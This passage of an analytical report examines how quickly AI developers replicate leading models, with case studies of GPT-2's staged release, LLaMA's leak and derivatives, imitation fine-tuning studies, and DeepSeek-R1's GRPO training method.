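A leak of the method itself would explain more. Ho repeats a rumour that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement, and finds it plausible. Anthropic released its reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in late February 2025, five months after that announcement and a month after R1. If the rumour is true, Anthropic spent most of those five months on something other than discovering the method, so release dates are a poor guide to how fast a well-equipped company can catch up. OpenAI had probably also finished o1 some time before announcing it, so rivals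 that heard about it early would have had longer to work than the dates suggest.

### How much the news alone explains

People knew from March 2023 that a model as good as GPT-4 was possible. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and finds that the open model Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4's release. R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came four months after o1-preview.

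The difference probably lies in the cost of the next step. Matching GPT-4 took a very large pretraining run. A developer that already had a good base model could add reasoning for far less, and DeepSeek reported spending $294,000 to turn V3 into R1. News of a result therefore helps developers catch up quickly if they have everything else in place, as it did when GPT-3 convinced Google and DeepMind. It does little for a developer that still lacks the compute. This fits the argument well, but it rests on two comparisons, and different companies caught up in each.

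OpenAI's announcement of o1 also revealed that large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning traces worked, and that performance kept rising as the company added compute. Rivals then knew where to look and had a reason to spend heavily. Those few sentences may have helped them more than many full papers, so the example supports the case for published methods as much as it weakens it.

Nobody knows how long others would have taken without o1. Tülu 3 suggests that academic researchers were already close to the basic technique. They might have needed much longer to discover that it kept producing gains at scale, because they lacked the compute to test it.

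### How far open models lag behind closed ones

If compute and know-how set the pace, developers of open models, who mostly have less compute, should trail the leaders by a fairly steady lag. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured this lag. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model on Epoch's index and found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months. They used a lenient rule that counted an open model as level if it outscored the closed one in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. Requiring a higher score outright would increase the lag to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

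Other measurements give longer lags. *How far behind are open models* (2026) measures how long after the first closed model an open one reached each score on 17 benchmarks. It distinguishes public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks.

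| Measurement | Lag of open models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's index, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| *How far behind are open models*, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, private tests | 8–10 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks | 4–7 months |

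Open models lag by longer on private tests than on public ones, which suggests that their developers tune them to the public tests. Faulty hosting may explain some of the difference, because testers who want to protect private questions often run open models through outside providers, whose versions can work slightly worse. Leading companies also sometimes keep their best models unreleased, and public measurements can't count those. The four-month figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

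These numbers can't show how the followers caught up, because a four-month lag could come from published methods, borrowed outputs or the followers' own research. The change in the lag over time is a little more informative. Between 2023 and 2026 the leading companies published less and hid their reasoning traces, yet Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose only from three months to four. If one of those routes had mattered far more than the rest, closing it should have had a larger effect. But the routes never all closed at once, since outputs remained on sale and DeepSeek and others kept publishing methods and weights.

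Ho weakly guesses that the capability gap has stayed about the same because the compute gap has, but two gaps that have both barely changed are poor evidence that one causes the other. *How far behind are open models* finds that the capability gap has varied. It was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. R1's weights and method have been public all that time, so publishing them did not keep open models close. Ho's point that leaders also copy from open releases would explain this, as would faster growth in the leaders' compute. AISI found the opposite trend in cyber capabilities, where the gap has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured for earlier open models.

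Ho thinks that American data-centre construction and export controls on chips could widen the compute gap in the near term. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening. Companies with more compute can also run more copies of their best models to speed up their own research. Ho thinks the gains are small so far but will probably grow within a few years, in which case having more compute would increasingly lead to having more know-how.

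### What a detour costs

A developer that can build a system without one part of a release may still take longer, and the missing part would have saved that time. RoseTTAFold's developers, for example, worked without DeepMind's paper, but after seven months their system was less accurate than DeepMind's.

The formula for falling training costs gives a rough idea of the size of such delays. Suppose a follower trains with $r$ times less compute than the leader, and the compute needed to match a given result falls by a factor $g$ each year. The follower can match the result after

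$$t = \frac{\ln r}{\ln g}$$

years. For a tenfold gap, the estimates of $g$ from Epoch AI and MIRI give these delays:

| Yearly fall in compute needed ($g$) | Delay with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|
| 3× | 25 months |
| 10× | 12 months |
| 16× | 10 months |
| 60× | 7 months |

The MIRI rates of 16 and 60 give delays close to the lag on private tests and longer than Epoch AI's figure of four months. The delay would be shorter if a developer with a tenth of the leaders' total budget made its final runs more than a tenth the size of theirs, which may be the case.

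In this formula, the delay depends on both the compute gap and how fast savings reach the follower. Published methods and borrowed outputs are among the things that raise $g$. If losing one of them cut $g$ from 16 to 8, a follower with a tenth of the compute would need 13 months to catch up instead of 10. Those three extra months are nearly as long as the whole lag that Epoch AI measured. Doubling the follower's compute at the original rate would save about the same amount of time, reducing the delay to 7 months.

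The fall from 16 to 8 is invented, because the published estimates of $g$ combine every route by which a follower learns. With GPT-2, we can directly observe the absence of one part of a release, because for nine months other developers had OpenAI's paper but not the full model.

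## GPT-2: was the method enough without the weights?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 with a paper on how it built the model, but did not release the full model until 5 November. It released three smaller versions before the full one, so the months in between are only an approximate test of whether the method was enough without the weights.

GPT-2 could continue an opening with a page or more of coherent text. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It also accepted that some researchers could reproduce the model and release it themselves. It hoped that holding back the weights would limit how many organisations did so at first, and give the field time to discuss how to publish such work.

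### What OpenAI published and what it kept back

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) described a transformer that largely followed OpenAI's earlier model, GPT, but had over ten times as many weights. The paper gave the number and width of the model's layers, its vocabulary size (50,257 tokens), the maximum length of text it could process at once (1,024 tokens) and a few small design changes.

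They also explained how they had chosen the training text. Bulk downloads of the web contain a lot of gibberish, so they kept only pages linked on Reddit, where other users had given the link a score of at least 3. This produced 45 million links. After removing duplicates and Wikipedia pages, they had about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, which they called WebText.

OpenAI withheld WebText, the training code and the larger models' weights, and replicators had to guess at details missing from the paper. OpenAI had tuned the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, by hand for each model size, but outsiders could not tell how the rate changed during training. They also had few details of how OpenAI had cleaned the text.

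OpenAI then released the four sizes in stages. The table includes their scores on LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage from a long context.

| Weights | Layers | LAMBADA accuracy | Date of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 12 | 46.0% | 14 February 2019 |
| 355 million | 24 | 55.5% | May 2019 |
| 774 million | 36 | 60.1% | 20 August 2019 |
| 1.5 billion | 48 | 63.2% | 5 November 2019 |

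OpenAI first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million parameters and later corrected its count, so both sets of numbers appear in writing from the time. The November date comes from ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019).

OpenAI published some of the full model's outputs well before its weights. In May, it released about 250,000 sample texts from each model size under each of two sampling settings, mainly to help researchers study how to detect machine-written text. The half a million short texts from the largest model were few compared with the 8 million documents in WebText, and the two student teams that tried to replicate GPT-2 that year trained on web pages instead.

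### Leahy's replication

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model the size of the full GPT-2 within about four months of the announcement. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that he had worked on it for 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and spent €600–800 of his own money. He had never used a transformer before. A Google programme for researchers gave him free use of a large cluster of its AI chips for about a week, and he thought the cluster was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used. In June he announced that he would release the model on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to.

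His model turned out to be much worse than GPT-2. The usual measure is *perplexity*, which shows how poorly a model predicts a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 8.6 means that the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 8.6 equally likely tokens. OpenAI helped Leahy measure his model, and he published the results in an *Addendum* to his post. The middle column adds the paper's figures for the smallest GPT-2.

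| Test (lower is better) | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights | GPT-2, 124 million weights | Leahy's model, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 29.41 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 35.13 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 65.85 | 202.29 |

Leahy had the architecture, the compute and a dataset collected much as OpenAI had collected its own, yet his model did worse on all three tests than a model OpenAI had already released with a twelfth as many weights. He blamed differences in how he had trained it. His chips did not have enough memory to train the full model with Adam, OpenAI's usual training algorithm, so he used one that needs less. He was also unsure how OpenAI had set the learning rate or used dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. He believed he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix, but he did not fix them.

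Leahy decided not to release the model. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release, discussions with other researchers changed his mind. In his addendum, he added that someone could save a good deal of compute by starting from his weak model and training it into a strong one. He also thought that releasing even a poor model would undermine his wider message. The compute argument supports the case for weights, since even a failed training run can save the next person some of the work.

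### OpenGPT-2

In late August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had no earlier experience with language models, released the weights of a model the size of the full GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, their own account with colleagues, puts the cost of training at about $50,000 at cloud prices, though Google gave them the compute. It reports perplexities similar to OpenAI's on most datasets.

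The students rebuilt the dataset from the paper's description. They took links with more than three up-votes from a public archive of Reddit posts, extracted the text, kept only English, and removed near-duplicates, Wikipedia pages and documents shorter than 128 tokens. Some of these choices were guesses. When OpenAI later published a sample of WebText, the students found documents as short as 40 tokens and none longer than 1,024, whereas they had set no upper limit. They tried several times to ask the GPT-2 team for details, without success.

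Gokaslan and Cohen took their training code from Grover, a model in the style of GPT-2 that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had presented in May in a study of machine-written fake news. They adapted the code to GPT-2's training objective and hardly changed its settings, because the Grover team had trained on a similarly large body of text. They also used the tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, that OpenAI had released with the small models.

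The Brown students probably did so much better than Leahy mainly because they had settings that someone else had already tested. Both had the GPT-2 paper and free compute from Google. Leahy did most of his work in April and May, when Grover had barely appeared, so he had to find his own settings. This compares only two projects, which also differed in their data. But it fits Cottier's estimate for GPT-3-like models that access to training code would save an inexperienced team much more time than an experienced one. OpenAI's paper was enough for the Brown students only after a more experienced team had turned it into working code.

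The rebuilt dataset has outlasted the model. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) describes new interest in it after chatbots became popular. OpenAI had not released WebText, but one paragraph about Reddit links gave others enough information to make a substitute.

### Larger models from Salesforce and Nvidia

Companies with their own compute went past GPT-2's size in the same months. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion weights that lets users choose the style and subject of a text by putting a code at the start. Training took about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's chips (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019, *CTRL*). Salesforce published the weights, the training settings and a full list of the sources of its 140 gigabytes of text, which included a version of WebText that the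 company had collected with public code. It did not release the text itself, but it gave away more than OpenAI had at that point.

Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion weights by August, over five times as many as GPT-2. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) explained how to split each layer across several chips to train a model too large for one chip's memory. The team published the code and full settings but did not list trained weights among the releases. At the reported speed, training the largest model took about nine days on 512 chips.

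Nvidia's results suggest that OpenAI had details that its paper left out. Nvidia's model with 355 million weights had the same number and width of layers as OpenAI's, but scored 45.2% on LAMBADA against OpenAI's 55.5%. With 2.5 billion weights it reached 61.7%, just below the full GPT-2, and only Nvidia's largest model passed GPT-2, with 66.5%. The two companies trained on different text and may have run the test slightly differently, so the gap can't be attributed to missing settings alone. On WikiText-103, a test of predicting Wikipedia articles, Nvidia's 2.5-billion model already beat GPT-2 comfortably, but Nvidia had trained on other Wikipedia articles, while OpenAI had left Wikipedia out.

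### How long others needed

OpenGPT-2 appeared in late August, after OpenAI's release on the 20th and a little over six months (187 to 198 days) after the announcement of GPT-2. OpenAI released its own full model after 264 days, nine to eleven weeks later than the students. OpenGPT-2 was very probably the first public model of the full size, since OpenAI had written on 20 August that nobody had yet released one.

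Six months is probably longer than others needed to build such a model, because several groups that could have released one chose not to. OpenAI had by then spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The Grover team held back its larger versions at first, as did AI21 Labs, which released only a model the size of those already public. Hugging Face also decided against releasing a large model. These decisions followed OpenAI's example and may have delayed the spread of GPT-2's capability as much as the missing weights did. OpenAI's information was incomplete, since Solaiman and colleagues say they were largely unable to find out how far other replication efforts had got.

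People who only wanted to use the full model waited about six months for weights they could have had on the first day, so in the earlier notation $C(\text{weights} \mid \text{method})$ was at most about six months for them. By November it had fallen almost to nothing. OpenGPT-2 and CTRL were both public, and in a Cornell University survey people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version released in August. OpenAI gave that small difference as a reason for releasing the full model. It also concluded in its report that secrecy no longer worked, because it had already described GPT-2 and released smaller versions, so motivated people could replicate the rest.

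Nobody can say how much sooner developers who wanted to train their own models would have succeeded with the weights. Nvidia trained a much larger model within about six months without them, and trained weights don't directly help in training a model of a different size from scratch. But a replicator with the weights might have noticed early that something was wrong by checking a half-trained model against the original. Leahy found out only after OpenAI stepped in. Only four outside research partners got the full model early, and they studied misuse, bias and detection under agreements that barred them from passing it on, so their experience doesn't show how fast a competitor would have moved.

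It is also uncertain how much the paper contributed. GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of a design that OpenAI had published in 2018, and other companies might have scaled it up without being told that the result was worth having. Before the announcement, OpenAI was unsure whether, or how quickly, other laboratories would build something similar. Still, a published method, some released code and roughly $50,000 of compute were enough for newcomers to match the result in about six months. Both student projects depended on Google for the compute, and a year later GPT-3 needed so much that most developers could not match it in the same way.

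### What it costs to repeat GPT-2 now

In May 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reproduced the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes on eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, for about $20. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, says he trained it on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, therefore put the price of a "GPT-2 class" model at around $20. Comparing that with the $50,000 for OpenGPT-2 exaggerates the fall in price, because OpenGPT-2 has about twelve times as many weights as Karpathy's model.

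A rough calculation separates the savings from faster chips from the savings in training text. Training a model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ FLOP, so the earlier formula for the cost of training R1 becomes

$$\text{cost} \approx \frac{6ND}{s \times 3600} \times p$$

Better hardware raises the chip's speed $s$ or lowers its hourly price $p$. Better methods mostly lower $D$, the amount of training text a model needs to reach a given quality. Nvidia's 2019 paper reports $s$ and $D$ for its GPT-2-style models, and Karpathy's run implies their values for 2024.

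| | Nvidia, 2019 | Karpathy, 2024 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip (FLOP per second) | 39 trillion | about 170 trillion | 4.4× |
| Tokens in training | 157 billion | 10 billion | 16× |
| Chip-hours for a model with 124 million weights | about 830 | 12 | 69× |

On these figures, using less text saved more than using faster chips. However, part of the speedup comes from better software, and Nvidia used the same number of tokens for all its models without looking for the smallest number that would work. The 16-fold saving counts as a gain from methods only if Karpathy's model is as good as one trained on far more text.

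By the same formula, training the full GPT-2, with its 1.5 billion weights, would cost about $250 using Karpathy's chips, speed and 10 billion tokens. A larger model usually needs more text to make good use of its size, and with Nvidia's 157 billion tokens the cost would be about $4,000. The cost of matching the 2019 model probably lies between these figures, which would be 13 to 200 times less than the Brown students' estimate. Faster chips and filtered text, neither of which came from OpenAI's 2019 paper, have made its method usable by people who could not have afforded it when the paper appeared.

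## LLaMA: what did the weights add to the paper?

Other developers had OpenAI's GPT-2 paper for almost nine months before they had the full model. Meta announced the LLaMA family of models on 24 February 2023, and developers had its paper and weights within a week of each other. OpenAI was already selling the outputs of stronger models by then. Some groups trained Meta's weights further on those outputs, while others used the paper to repeat Meta's training from the beginning. Because both kinds of project started from the same release and reported much of what they spent, we can compare the routes over a single spring.

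### What Meta published, and how the weights got out

LLaMA consists of four base models, with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) started from the Chinchilla rule for matching a model's size to its training text, but used much more text than it recommends. The rule recommends 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion weights, while Meta trained its smallest model on a trillion, and it was still improving at the end. The 13-billion model beat GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth of the weights, and it could run on a single chip.

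Outsiders learned far more from this paper than from OpenAI's paper on GPT-2. Touvron and colleagues gave the learning rate for each model size and explained how it fell during training, which Leahy had been unable to find out for GPT-2. They also named the published models from which they took their main design changes.

All the training text came from public sources. About 67% was filtered text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and 15% came from C4, a cleaned dataset made from the same archive. Code from GitHub, Wikipedia and books supplied 4.5% each, scientific preprints 2.5%, and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 2%. The paper also gives the number of times training went through each source, so a reader can work out how much text to collect. If training drew a share $s_i$ of its $D$ tokens from source $i$ and went through that source $e_i$ times, the source contained

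$$n_i = \frac{s_i D}{e_i}$$

tokens. For Common Crawl, with 1.4 trillion tokens in all and 1.1 passes, that comes to about 850 billion. The seven sources together come to about 1.26 trillion.

The four final training runs took 1.77 million chip-hours on Nvidia's A100. Touvron and colleagues estimated that developing the models used 2,048 of these chips for about five months, or roughly 7.5 million chip-hours, so the final runs were just under a quarter of the total. A replicator could use the paper to avoid much of the remaining computation, or the weights to avoid all 7.5 million chip-hours.

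Meta licensed the weights for noncommercial use only and planned to consider applications one by one from academics, industry laboratories, and people in government and civil society, according to its *Introducing LLaMA* (2023). On 3 March, a week after applications opened, someone uploaded a torrent of the model (a file that lets people download it from one another's computers) to the forum 4chan, Computing reported in *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*.

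Meta did not deny the leak and seems to have tried to contain it. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes a takedown request that Meta sent to the code-hosting site GitHub over one user's copy. The request had little effect. In *RedPajama training progress at 440 billion tokens* (24 April 2023), Together, an AI company that was repeating LLaMA's training, described the weights as readily available. Two American senators later accused Meta of minimal vetting and of failing to foresee the leak, in a letter that Senator Josh Hawley's office published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023).

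### The weights track: Alpaca and Vicuna

People began using the weights before anyone had improved them. By 11 March, a program called llama.cpp was running the 7-billion-parameter model at ten seconds per token on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. Willison, in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, also notes a version running on a phone two days later. The program stored each weight in four bits, which shrank the file to about 3.4 gigabytes. This required the weights and software, but no text from any other model.

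LLaMA was a base model, however, and often failed to follow instructions. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University fixed that on 13 March with *Alpaca*. They started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written for Self-Instruct, an earlier published method of generating training data. They showed these to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, and had it write 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the new examples took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100.

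Five of the students then compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The test questions covered tasks such as writing emails and social media posts, and the team warned that its evaluation was limited. The team also found that Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003, in one case wrongly naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

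Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and several other universities released a larger model, Vicuna, on 30 March. They trained it on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT, so they didn't have to pay OpenAI for the outputs. They adapted Alpaca's training scripts to long conversations and fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA in a day on eight chips, for about $300.

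To test Vicuna, LMSYS gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to 80 questions and asked it to score both out of ten. *Vicuna* (2023) puts the model's total at 92% of ChatGPT's, though the team called the evaluation "non-scientific". Vicuna's score depended on the opponent, with its answers earning 704 points beside Alpaca's and 638 beside ChatGPT's. The team also found GPT-4 a poor judge of mathematics and code, two of Vicuna's weak areas.

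### The paper track: RedPajama and OpenLLaMA

The licence gave other groups a reason to repeat work Meta had already done. A business could download the leaked weights but had no right to use them commercially. Alpaca and Vicuna inherited that restriction, along with OpenAI's ban on using its outputs to develop competing models. Willison (2023) took the number of projects built on LLaMA in two months, despite the licence, as a sign of strong demand for a fully open alternative.

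On 17 April, Together and its partners, mostly university groups, released the first part of a project to reproduce LLaMA. This was RedPajama, a rebuilt version of LLaMA's training text, with 1.2 trillion tokens from the same seven kinds of source. The LLaMA paper did not specify every detail of the filtering, so the team adjusted its quality filters until each source had roughly as many tokens as Meta had reported. The team published the text and the code for preparing it.

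Together then tested the dataset separately from LLaMA's design. It trained a model with the architecture of Pythia-7B, an open model from EleutherAI, so that any difference from Pythia would come from the text. After 440 billion tokens, the new model scored 0.416 on HELM, a set of tests from Stanford, against 0.400 for Pythia-7B and 0.465 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Pythia had trained on 300 billion tokens, and the two models scored about the same at that point, so this early result was weak evidence that the new text was better. The run used 3,072 older Nvidia chips at an American government laboratory.

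Two Berkeley researchers, Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu, trained OpenLLaMA on RedPajama's text, using the architecture, learning-rate schedule and other settings from Meta's paper. Willison (2023) noted a first version on 3 May, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens. The finished model, trained on a trillion tokens, came out in the following weeks, and the team had also released a 13-billion-parameter model by 19 June, according to The Decoder's *OpenLLaMA is a fully open-source LLM, now ready for business* (2023).

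OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA* reports that its finished 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.55 over 21 scores, against 0.53 for Meta's. Two of the 21 scores account for the whole lead, so it is safer to treat the models as equal. The comparison still shows that two researchers with a rebuilt dataset and enough chips could match LLaMA at that size by following Meta's paper.

### Why the weights track was faster

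The table counts days from Meta's announcement on 24 February. The chip-hours are my own arithmetic from the developers' figures.

| Track | What became public | Days | Chip-hours of training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7-billion LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi (11 March) | 15 | none | 10 seconds per token |
| Weights and outputs | Alpaca, 7 billion (13 March) | 17 | 24 | 90 wins, 89 losses against text-davinci-003 |
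| Weights and outputs | Vicuna, 13 billion (30 March) | 34 | about 190 | 92% of ChatGPT's total, with GPT-4 as judge |
| Paper | RedPajama dataset (17 April) | 52 | none | 1.2 trillion tokens |
| Paper | RedPajama 7-billion model, partly trained (24 April) | 59 | not published | 0.416 on HELM (LLaMA: 0.465) |
| Paper | OpenLLaMA 7 billion, first version (by 3 May) | 68 | about 25,000 | no score at hand |
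| Paper | OpenLLaMA 7 billion, finished (by 19 June) | 68–115 | about 126,000 | 0.55 average (LLaMA: 0.53) |

The scores measure different things, because Alpaca and Vicuna are assistants and OpenLLaMA is a base model. The chip-hours are only roughly comparable, since Geng and Liu used Google's chips and Meta used Nvidia's. But correcting for the chips would not close the gap of several thousand times between Alpaca's 24 chip-hours and OpenLLaMA's 126,000. Meta's own run for the 7-billion-parameter model took 82,432 chip-hours. At the price of about $1.56 per chip-hour that Vicuna's developers paid for cheap, interruptible cloud chips, Meta's run would have cost about $130,000, which the Stanford team did not have to spend.

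Compute explains why replicating LLaMA was expensive better than it explains why it took so long. On the 2,048 chips that Meta used for its largest model, training the 7-billion-parameter model would take about 40 hours. The replicators lacked a cluster like that. Google gave Geng and Liu part of their compute, as it had for both student replications of GPT-2, and Stability AI provided the chips for their 13-billion-parameter model. The replicators also had no text to train on until RedPajama came out, 52 days after the announcement. A large company with its own chips and web data could probably have replicated the small LLaMA models in a few weeks.

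These dates give a rough value for $C(\text{weights} \mid \text{method})$. Anyone could download the 7-billion LLaMA from day 7, and a model of the same quality trained from the paper arrived between day 68 and day 115. The weights saved people without a large cluster about two to three and a half months. They saved more time for the 65-billion model, since Meta needed twelve times as many chip-hours to train it as the 7-billion model, and OpenLLaMA's largest model by 19 June had 13 billion weights. A company that respected the licence saved almost no time, because it could not build a product on Meta's weights.

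These figures assume that the replicators would have worked at the same pace without the leak, which is doubtful. The leak may have slowed them by making their work less urgent, but the weights also helped them directly. Together said it chose LLaMA as a target partly because the weights were readily available for comparison. Geng and Liu ran Meta's model through their own tests and got slightly different scores from those in Meta's paper, which they attributed to differences in how the tests were run. Without the weights, they could have compared their model only with Meta's published scores, and might have mistaken that difference for a fault in their training.

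The paper track also produced data that others could reuse, since RedPajama's text is not tied to any one model. *RedPajama*, a later paper from the project, reports that the project's two datasets together contain more than 100 trillion tokens.

### Whose speed was Alpaca's?

Alpaca supports the case for model outputs as well as the case for released weights. Taori and colleagues named two obstacles to building such a model on an academic budget: getting a strong pretrained model and getting good instruction data. LLaMA provided the model, and text-davinci-003 provided the data, which the team collected using the published Self-Instruct method. The team could not have built Alpaca the way it did in March 2023 without all three, so, as in the example of the invented Laboratory B, nobody can credit its 17-day speed to one of them alone.

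The weights were probably harder to replace than the instruction data in March 2023, although a base model alone would not have given anyone an assistant. OpenAI had been selling text-davinci-003's outputs before LLaMA appeared. Developers could already download older open models such as EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, but they lacked a model as good as LLaMA at a size they could afford to train further. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects, Touvron and colleagues report 33.6% for GPT-NeoX-20B, 35.1% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 46.9% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The instruction data had more substitutes. Vicuna used conversations from a different OpenAI model, and Meta raised its 65-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 63.4% to 68.9% with a short round of training on instruction data, following a protocol that Google researchers had published.

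The Stanford team may not have needed the leak to build Alpaca. Academic researchers could apply to Meta for LLaMA's weights, and the team asked Meta for guidance before releasing Alpaca's.

### What imitation taught the models

Alpaca's near-tie with text-davinci-003 and Vicuna's 92% made it seem that a few hundred dollars' worth of ChatGPT's text could bring an open model level with a closed one. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning three base models, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, on between 300,000 and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. The answers came from ShareGPT, a public collection comparing human and ChatGPT answers, and chatbots on Discord.

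About 70 paid raters then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The researchers had left out coding prompts, which such raters can't judge reliably. GPT-4, used as a second judge, showed the same pattern of preferences, which casts doubt on Vicuna's 92% as a measure of ability.

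Tests with known answers gave a very different picture. The researchers used MMLU, a coding test called HumanEval, and Natural Questions, which asks for short facts. Training on the broad mixture of ChatGPT's answers improved none of these scores, and adding more of it did not help. Moving to a larger base model raised them steadily. The results for Natural Questions also include a second experiment, in which the models trained on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test:

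| Model | Before imitation | After the broad mixture | After the targeted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

The targeted examples closed nearly two thirds of the gap between the 13-billion-parameter model and ChatGPT. Imitation can evidently transfer a narrow skill, but some of the changes in this table may reflect the form of the answers. The test accepts only exact matches, so training on full, conversational answers like ChatGPT's could lower a model's score, and training on answers of a few words could raise it, without changing what the model knows. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that conversational training pulled the models away from the kind of answers that score well on the tests.

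The raters were responding mostly to style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% afterwards, almost as often as a second answer from ChatGPT. GPT-4 judged 57% of LLaMA's answers to have an authoritative tone before the training and 98% afterwards. In one example, the imitation model compared two reinforcement-learning algorithms in the same layout as ChatGPT, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was completely wrong.

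Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the imitation models had copied ChatGPT's manner much more than its ability, and that open developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation data. Two of the colleagues, Geng and Liu, were building such a base model, OpenLLaMA. The group still saw value in imitation, which made the models much better at following instructions and less toxic, and spared developers the expense of writing fine-tuning data by hand. A developer whose base model was already as strong as a rival's could copy the rival's manner cheaply.

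The experiment tested only models that learned by imitating ChatGPT's outputs. The researchers did not try using ChatGPT to steer reinforcement learning, which they acknowledged might have worked better. Most of their data was ordinary chat, in which ChatGPT showed little of the reasoning behind its answers. By contrast, Epoch AI's estimates point to real gains in mathematics and science for the small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning traces in 2025.

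## DeepSeek-R1: the training method against the reasoning traces

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 with a paper on its training method, and anyone who sent the model a problem could read its whole reasoning trace. The traces gave open developers more to copy than ChatGPT had given those building on LLaMA. Other developers could therefore repeat R1's training or train a model to imitate its traces. By early May, about twenty projects had tried one or the other, nearly all on models from Alibaba's Qwen family, so R1 allows a more direct comparison of method and outputs than GPT-2 or LLaMA did.

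### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek began with R1-Zero, the version of V3 that learned to reason without worked examples. According to its paper on R1, DeepSeek used a template that instructed the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and an automatic check scored each answer 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The model also received a separate reward of equal weight for using the tags, and neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning.

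The training algorithm was *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek had published in 2024. It scores each answer relative to the other answers to the same problem, using the advantage $A_i$ described earlier, which is the answer's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If four of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 use the tags properly, the mean reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. With $k$ correct answers, the advantage is $\sqrt{(16-k)/k}$ for a correct answer and $-\sqrt{k/(16-k)}$ for a wrong one.

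| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

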